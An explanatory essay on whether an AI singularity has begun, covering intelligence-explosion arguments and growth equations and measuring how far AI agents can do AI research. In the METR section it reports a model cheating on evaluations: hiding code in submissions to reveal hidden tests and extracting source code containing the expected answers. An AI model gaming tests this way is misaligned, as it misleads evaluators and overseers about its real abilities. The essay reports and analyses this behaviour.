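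Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the idea of machines overtaking people. They argue that "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. According to The Week, they also warn that machines that talk like people tempt us to imagine a mind at work, so that a security failure at OpenAI sounds like an awakening. Müller makes a related criticism, arguing that Kurzweil and Bostrom assume all intelligent beings can be ranked along a single dimension of intelligence.

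This is a sound objection to any claim that AI has "reached" or "passed" human intelligence. It is weaker against Good, because his machine surpasses people at every activity and so would come out ahead however one weighted them.

Bostrom responds more favorably to the declarations. The Week reports that he compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where whoever crosses the event horizon can never return but notices nothing special at the moment of crossing. If that comparison holds, the fact that life feels normal is not evidence either way about whether the singularity has begun.

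A boundary can be measured even if people cross it without noticing, which Bostrom's image tends to obscure. The horizon of a non-spinning black hole lies about three kilometres from its centre for every solar mass, so a traveller who knew the mass and her own position could calculate that she had crossed it. For AI, the corresponding measurements would be how much research the systems do and how fast progress is.

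Settling the definition would not end the dispute. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts agree on the test for a singularity but disagree about whether it has begun.

### The best case for the declarations

The best case for Altman and Musk's position is based on Good's loop, because agents now do part of the work of developing the next generation of models. If an intelligence explosion is coming, its first stage would probably look much like this, with people still in charge and modest gains.

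A singularity would also be hard to recognise in the data. In the earlier example, computing power doubles after 12 months and then after another 6. For the first year, that curve can be identical to one that doubles steadily every 12 months. After 18 months, the accelerating curve is at 4 times its starting value and the steady one at 2.8, a gap that a noisy benchmark could easily hide. The accelerating curve is then only six months from the singularity, so unmistakable proof may come too late to be useful.

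The heads of AI companies see models and internal results before anyone else. People have also already got used to a lot of change in AI. Altman asks his readers to imagine being told in 2020 that something close to AGI would exist by 2025. That prediction would have sounded absurd then, but people can now reasonably argue about whether it came true.

All of this supports a claim that the singularity may have begun. But a technology in the fast part of an S-curve would look the same from the inside, and it would later level off. Altman's privileged access helps his case only if he reports what he has seen, and he cited no internal results on the podcast. Marcus thinks outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't refute Altman's claim. The evidence roughly supports the view of the technology executive Robert Szczerba.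 In remarks quoted by The Week, he allows that a "gentler singularity" may be under way but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

### Whether to keep the word

There is a reasonable case for keeping "singularity" as the name of a hypothesis. Müller doubts much of the story but argues that it is worth discussing even if it is very unlikely, because the stakes are so high and the sceptics may be wrong. Vinge's version also includes the idea, missing from "rapid progress", that people may lose the ability to foresee what comes next.

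The word "singularity" does more harm than good as a description of 2026. Speakers can use it to make a weak claim, that AI is improving and people are adapting, sound like a much stronger one about the end of human control. Critics can then refute the strong claim without addressing the weak one, and both sides think they have won. The New Republic calls Kurzweil's singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design", but the July declarations were even vaguer, because Kurzweil at least named a date and a mechanism.

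Narrower claims avoid this. The Week quotes Szczerba's advice that business owners should know what their AI systems can do today without supervision, and what evidence would show autonomy growing faster than their controls. AI companies could answer similar questions about research by publishing the share of experiments that agents choose and run, the time between model generations, and how long staff take to notice and stop an agent that has left its permitted area. If a company said "Agents cut the gap between our last two models from eight months to five" instead of "This is the moment", other researchers could ask how it measured the change.

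## The argument for runaway AI progress and its mathematics

Suppose agents did cut the gap between two models from eight months to five. The next gap might be three months, or it might be five again because the easy savings had gone. People who expect runaway progress think the gaps would keep shrinking. Their argument has four premises:

1. Agents will do most AI research.
2. This will speed up AI progress.
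3. The speed-up will feed itself, because better AI does more and better research, and the feedback will be strong enough to overcome the frictions that slow research down.
4. The resulting AI will change society faster than society can adapt.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent version of the argument. More than 20 people signed it in September, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate their own research. The signatories call the evidence preliminary and claim only that an intelligence explosion is possible.

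### How the premises connect

Chan and colleagues expect agents to take over AI research before most other work, because AI research is nearly all digital and many of its results are easy to score. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's, and the first company to automate the research gains a large commercial advantage.

The expected speed-up comes largely from the number of AI researchers that could run at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is one researcher's daily output, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level models will cost no more to run than today's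 and that OpenAI uses none of its chips to serve paying customers. It also counts tokens rather than insight, and Chan and colleagues concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

The feedback starts when this workforce builds a better model, which then becomes the next workforce. Four things can slow this feedback. Ideas get harder to find, and researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments use up compute, and training uses up data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. And some steps, such as long training runs, take months no matter how many researchers there are.

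The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had already worried about what such a workforce would do to society. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he asked readers to imagine a century of inventions, including cars, aeroplanes, lasers and the hydrogen bomb, arriving in a single year. Chan and colleagues worry more specifically that some threats would speed up more than their remedies. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly software, so defenders have a better chance of keeping pace. Society could therefore adapt in time to some changes but not others.

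### Which conclusions need all four

All four premises are needed only for the strongest conclusion, that AI progress will run away and leave people unable to follow or steer events. This is roughly what von Neumann and Vinge had in mind. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones hold should give all four together a 41 per cent chance.

An intelligence explosion requires that agents do the research, that progress speeds up, and that faster progress causes further acceleration. It could happen without overwhelming society. For example, AI could advance rapidly in mathematics while laboratories, factories and regulators limited change elsewhere to roughly its present pace.

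Rapid AI progress could overwhelm society even without an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI made research ten times faster and then never got any faster, people would face a decade of progress every year. So most of the practical worry would remain even if a sceptic showed that runaway feedback, and therefore a singularity, would not happen.

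### Chalmers's argument

The feedback is the oldest part of the argument, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave it its most careful statement. He uses "AI" for machines of at least human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He then argues in three steps:

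1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step is also subject to the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages, bans and unwillingness to continue.

One of his reasons for expecting AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too. He argues that AI+ would follow because people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm, which programmers can usually improve. Human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it offers no obvious way to make each generation more intelligent than the last.

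The step to AI++ repeats Good's reasoning about machines that design machines. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, and that every system can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. A hundredfold gain then takes 49 generations, or about 33 years at eight months each, so the argument could be sound even if progress did not look like an explosion. Chalmers bases the speed on a separate assumption, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains.

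He calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If the gains instead halve with each generation, intelligence soon levels off. He gives only thin evidence that the gains won't shrink this way. He observes that Alan Turing's small advantage in design ability over an average person seems to have been enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance.

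Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Thorstad is right about the example, but this leaves the thesis unsupported rather than refuted. Researchers have to measure whether returns diminish, and how fast.

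Chalmers himself thought the likeliest obstacle was motivation, meaning that people or machines might choose not to build the next system.

### The growth equation

Let A be a measure of how good AI is, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A is rising. Models of the feedback often start from this equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how much a better AI helps. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. When p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles it, and when p is above 1, it more than doubles it. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that Chan and colleagues use for a different quantity.)

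With k = 1 per year and A starting at 1, three values of p give the following:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth. With p at 0.5, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. With p at 1.5, each fourfold gain takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 4 takes a year, from 4 to 16 takes six months, and from 16 to 64 takes three months. All the remaining fourfold gains happen in the three months after that.

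The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a formula for every exponent p above 1. If p = (n + 1)/n, then A after t years is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite when t reaches n. The last column of the table shows the case n = 2.

Any p above 1 gives a singularity in this equation, but the date depends heavily on p, which is almost impossible to measure when it is near 1. With p = 1.1, A becomes infinite after ten years. After one year, A is 2.87, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth (p = 1), and no existing test of AI could reliably detect that difference. After nine years, A is 10 billion, compared with about 8,100 under exponential growth.

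### Where the exponent comes from

The growth equation has a high exponent if research is easy. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, each new unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. A constant number of people working at a steady pace then produce the familiar exponential rise in computer speed. If computers create the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their own speed V, then dV/dt = V², which is the growth equation with p = 2, and a singularity arrives after one unit of time.

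Moravec leaves out the reasons why research gets harder. Economists add them with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, part of what they call semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, technology comes from research, but steady progress depends on a growing number of researchers. The central equation is:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 1.6 times as much progress, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate to 71 per cent of what it was, for the same number of researchers. If the number of human researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate keeps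 falling as A rises.

Full automation changes what L is. If AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently it uses compute, then the research workforce is the amount of compute, C, times A. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute held constant, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β or, since β is positive, when λ/β exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues derive the same exponent and define their returns to research effort, r, as λ/β, so their condition for accelerating progress, r above 1, is the same as p above 1.

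In the example, doubling A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.71. The net factor is 1.15, so each doubling of A takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. Here r is 1.4 and p is 1.2. If β were 0.9, r would be 0.78, and each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last.

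The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, r is 2 and p is 1.4. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 2 but lowers p to 1.2. If k = 1 and A starts at 1, the singularity comes after 2.5 years in the first case and 5 years in the second.

Jones's λ is at most 1, because he thought researchers got in one another's way. Solomonoff expected a machine n times as large to do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share everything, while human scientists can share only what they can put into words. Chan and colleagues use an average λ of 1.40 in their calculation, which is closer to Solomonoff's view than to Jones's.

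### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When the speed of progress is a power of A, every curve that grows faster than all exponentials also has a singularity. Ord shows that this does not hold for growth equations in general. The time A takes to become infinite is the sum of the times needed for each small rise, where each time is the size of the rise divided by the speed at that level. If the sum over all levels is finite, there is a singularity. For dA/dt = A log A, the sum is infinite. Starting from 2, with time in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date.

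Such growth is conceivable if, for example, A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as that number grows. Still, Ord admits that it would take luck for progress to fall in this narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity. The range becomes much wider once he drops the assumption that progress is continuous.

AI models arrive in steps, since a company designs, trains and tests each model before putting it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains are.

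His main result, the singularity theorem, gives the exact conditions. A has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times, added together without end, come to a finite total.
- The gains in A, added together without end, exceed every limit.

Generation times can approach zero without producing a singularity. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total still grows without limit, though slowly. The first thousand generations take seven and a half years and the first million take 14. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years, and a singularity follows even if every generation adds the same fixed amount to A.

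Ord illustrates how sharp the border is with two extreme cases. When generation times shrink as 1/n, there is no singularity, even though each generation multiplies A by 2^A. When they shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity, even though generation n adds only 1/n to A.

The process without a singularity can grow much faster at first. If A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, that process takes A to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, all in a little over two years. The process with a singularity takes A to about 70 in the first 50 years and becomes infinite after roughly a hundred. A mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to danger, since the process without one is far more worrying for this decade.

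### Solomonoff's doublings

When Solomonoff wrote, the price of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace depended on the size of the computer science community, and asked what would happen once people could buy artificial computer scientists. His equations reach infinity after about 5 years if the first year's spending would buy, at starting prices, as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, more than 21.

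Ord gives a simpler version in which AIs do the research and computing speed doubles after their first two years of work. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … equals 4, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings come at 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. Speed has then increased 2⁵, or 32-fold, by year four, rather than becoming infinite. After that it doubles four times a year, which is ordinary exponential growth at the very fast rate of 16-fold annually.

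A three-month loop is realistic for language models, since Chan and colleagues report that leading training runs can take that long or longer. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving a model they have already trained. Other loops can be much longer or shorter. Ord estimates that designing a new chip-making technology takes decades and redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, but he expects an agent that only rewrites its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly. He finds it very unlikely that the time for the whole process could approach zero.

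He therefore thinks a plausible explosion would begin with exponential growth at human speed, then accelerate as generation times fell. Once they could fall no further, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually level off.

Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, which also depends on how much each generation adds. Doubling times can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, if each generation multiplies A by more than the last did. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would look like the approach to a singularity, but if the pattern continued, A would stay finite at every date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

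### What the equations leave out

There is no agreement on what the number A in all these equations should measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. Ord shows that switching between such scales cannot create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows past every limit by some date, so does its logarithm.

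A measure can become infinite when performance reaches a maximum. An agent that makes one mistake in 100 steps is 99 per cent reliable, and one that makes a mistake in 1,000 steps is 99.9 per cent reliable. If the mistakes stopped, reliability would reach 100 per cent, but the average run between mistakes would become infinite. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is roughly this second kind of measure. An agent with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly on the sort of task METR uses, but might still be unable to learn on the job.

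Chalmers avoids the need to measure intelligence by basing the argument on an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and that is linked to the abilities people care about. If the link is weak, programming skill could explode while the capacity to cure diseases or win wars barely improved. He thinks there will be enough links to make an explosion interesting, but calls their strength an open question.

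Economic models mostly avoid the problem by letting A stand for efficiency. The explosive growth in these models is in the number of AI researchers rather than in how intelligent each one is. Ord treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to more capable models by assuming that capability adds to the effective workforce in direct proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Their version also ignores shortages of compute and data. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, so applying them to millions of new researchers is a long extrapolation.

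Physical limits guarantee that the equations eventually fail. Chips can run only so fast, some problems have to be solved one step at a time, and r must fall below 1 at some point, as Chan and colleagues accept. Solomonoff took the infinity in his model as a sign that the equations were breaking down. Ord replies that a curve can be a good model for a while even if it eventually fails. If the ceiling is a million times higher than today's level, a curve that fits most of the way up describes nearly all the growth that matters.

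The ceiling may also be close. Thorstad recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population, which had been growing faster and faster. Their curve reached infinity in 2026, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

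## Can AI agents do AI research?

The equations for runaway progress all assume that AI systems already do the research. People can test whether agents can do this. By November 2026, METR had compared agents with people on timed tasks, AI companies had published figures from their own laboratories, and a group of researchers had given agents questions from unpublished papers. The results look contradictory, mostly because AI research includes jobs as different as fixing a crashed program and choosing which questions to study.

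### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's researchers proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They rate a task by how long a skilled person needs for it, then look for the length at which an AI system starts to fail. The research institute behind Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

1. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks against the clock. The original tasks took them from one second to 16 hours.
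2. An agent attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It gives the agent's chance of success at any task length, with length on a logarithmic scale.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it passes 80.

The curve has a simple formula in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a task that takes a person time t:

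odds of success = (h/t)^k

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so if k is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR found a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about three hours, which makes k roughly 0.8.

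A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the agent may finish it far sooner. The horizon is also weak evidence of how agents would perform in other occupations. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task, and that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research. This limitation matters less for AI research, which consists largely of such work.

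| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

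The first four values come from the expanded task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, before a March correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20 per cent.

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew about 270-fold in three years, doubling every four and a half months. METR's own January estimates of the doubling time vary with the starting date, from 196 days for the whole series since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

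The fastest growth rate is also based on the fewest models. The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, takes up a sizeable share of compute. After that, companies would no longer be able to increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending.

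### Where the measurement runs out

If an agent passes nearly all of METR's tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time could be almost anywhere beyond the longest of them. METR therefore gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as placing the model "at the upper end of what [METR] can measure without new tasks". METR regards estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

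Adding longer tasks is expensive because experts have to spend days on each one. In January, METR had 31 long tasks but had measured how long people take on only five of them, and it estimated the rest. If those estimates are twice the true times, the best models' time horizons are overstated.

Another problem is cheating. In June, METR (2026) detected it more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

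The horizon then depends on how METR counts those runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly five times, cheating three times and failing twice. Its success rate is 50 per cent if METR counts the cheats as failures, 80 per cent if it counts them as successes and 71 per cent if it discards them. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depends heavily on such choices, so no single estimate of its horizon means much. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

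METR has since used other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of conceptual reasoning. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of this evaluation.

METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That fits the earlier series, since a task length of 16 hours in March, doubling at that pace, would have reached about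 46 hours by Astra's release in early September. But the human times for the new, much longer tasks are estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how large a part Claude plays in the company's AI research. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic devised the scale and used its own models to rate its own research. The futurist Ramez Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that in Anthropic's chart Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of tasks but completes none autonomously.

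A share like this can jump even if ability rises gradually. If many pupils in a class are just below the pass mark, a few extra points each can take the class from almost everyone failing to a quarter passing. The index is decent evidence that Anthropic's staff now hand over larger pieces of work, but it doesn't show that Claude became 26 times better at research.

That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction a person can give. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

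OpenAI gets these figures from an AI classifier that reads records of its researchers' sessions with agents. The classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and these probably include much of the open-ended work that is hardest to automate.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts only tasks that agents finished on their own. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. According to the Argentine news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the gain may come from researchers changing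 which tasks they delegate.

Infobae also describes a survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. The question closely matches the company's threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that level. An assistant worth more than one engineer is very valuable, but it still needs a researcher to work with.

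### Fifteen minutes or a week

Naam draws a much less impressive number from OpenAI's September data. Agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and he puts their 80 per cent horizon for January to July at about 15 minutes. He extrapolates a METR-style 80 per cent horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long, for GPT-5.6 Sol from its scores on other benchmarks.

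In November, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put the horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a machine can mark, and that the gap between them and real work is widening. (He also doubts that AI's contribution to its own improvement is strong enough to sustain itself.)

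Much of the gap may come from measuring tasks by different people's working times. METR bases task length on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If an OpenAI researcher were ten times faster, a four-hour METR task would take them 24 minutes, and the 16-fold gap would shrink to less than twofold. Naam's November gaps are larger, at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, but they compare real work with extrapolated horizons that METR never measured.

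The choice of success rate matters at least as much. OpenAI's October figures allow a rough METR-style curve, with each range of task lengths placed at its logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). On this curve, the success rate is 50 per cent for tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80 per cent for tasks of about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure. The March figures give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. So the 50 per cent horizon doubled roughly every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed.

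Each of these curves has only two data points, and researchers may have delegated different tasks in October than in March. Still, the pattern would explain why METR reports rapid growth while Naam sees little. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found, in tests of agents, that accuracy rose steadily while reliability lagged. The 80 per cent figure is probably the better guide for automating research, because a project contains hundreds of tasks and someone has to find the ones that went wrong.

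### Questions without an answer key

METR's software tasks and OpenAI's classifier both need a clear outcome, so developers who wanted to test agents on open-ended research have mostly turned to peer review. Lu and colleagues described one such agent, The AI Scientist from the company Sakana, in *Nature* in March 2026. In 2025, the system had produced three papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do beforehand.

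That was an achievement for a system working without human help, but it was one paper out of three, and workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. The company Intology reports that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a major conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that peer review is too noisy to show whether AI agents can do research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers, which cost little to produce, and announce only those that are accepted.

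In their alternative, which they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agent couldn't find the answers online. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables was built to handle. The researchers who wrote each submission, after months of work on the same question, then graded the agent's paper.

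The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the data paper 1. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

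The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own ideas about the right approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on OpenClaw. But nobody has published the same test on the stronger models released since. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at AI companies is open-ended in this way and how much is improving a known score, which agents do far better.

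### Writing code

Agents have made the most progress in writing code. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May, up from the "low single-digits" before its coding agent launched in February 2025. This is Anthropic's own count, in which a line of routine code counts as much as the line that makes an experiment work. People still have to check the output, and human code review is now the bottleneck for Anthropic's programmers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

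OpenAI has published figures on how much of the work agents can finish without such help. The success rates in the table all come from its November report, some of them as reported in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and in an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks agents completed on their own |
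| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79 per cent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 per cent |
| Communication | 69 per cent |
| Analysis | 58 per cent |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 per cent |
| Launching training runs | 35 per cent |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29 per cent |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25 per cent |

Several of the lowest rates are for building software, the skill agents are best known for. So a model can write most of a company's code and still fail at most of the harder programming tasks without human guidance.

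### Running experiments

In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, agents did all the engineering. They set up hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of chip time and wrote code that reproduced every result. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Nine of the 11 trial collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

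Agents have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark that supplies the code and data behind published papers, AI systems reproduced about 20 per cent of the results in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later.

Experiments at an AI company are hard for agents to run because they use huge shared systems, where a mistake can waste a lot of compute. OpenAI's agents can reliably monitor a training run, but they succeed at launching one only about a third of the time. OpenAI's researchers are each running more experiments than before, though the company notes that its supply of compute has also grown.

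The agents in the trial managed their resources poorly. Each used less than half of its budget for model use, even though it could see the balance and had been told to spend it. A human researcher with a weak paper and money left would normally have run a bigger experiment.

### Choosing questions

Agents have made much less progress in deciding what to investigate. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited all of them to people.

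Researchers' accounts of where their ideas came from changed slightly with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Some of the researchers who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

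Choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing the project. At this narrower task, Anthropic's best model chose better than the human researchers 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. Parity would be 50 per cent, so the later figure is striking, but it is Anthropic's own and covers only sessions in which people had already chosen the problem.

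The shadow evaluations support the same conclusion. Both reviewers found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The human authors supplied the questions, so nobody tested whether the agents would have thought of them.

People have also been wrong about which research jobs are safe from automation. Hindustan Times notes that designing new algorithms seemed safe until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began to do it. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs and keeps those that score best on automatic tests, so people still have to choose what the tests measure.

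### Judging results

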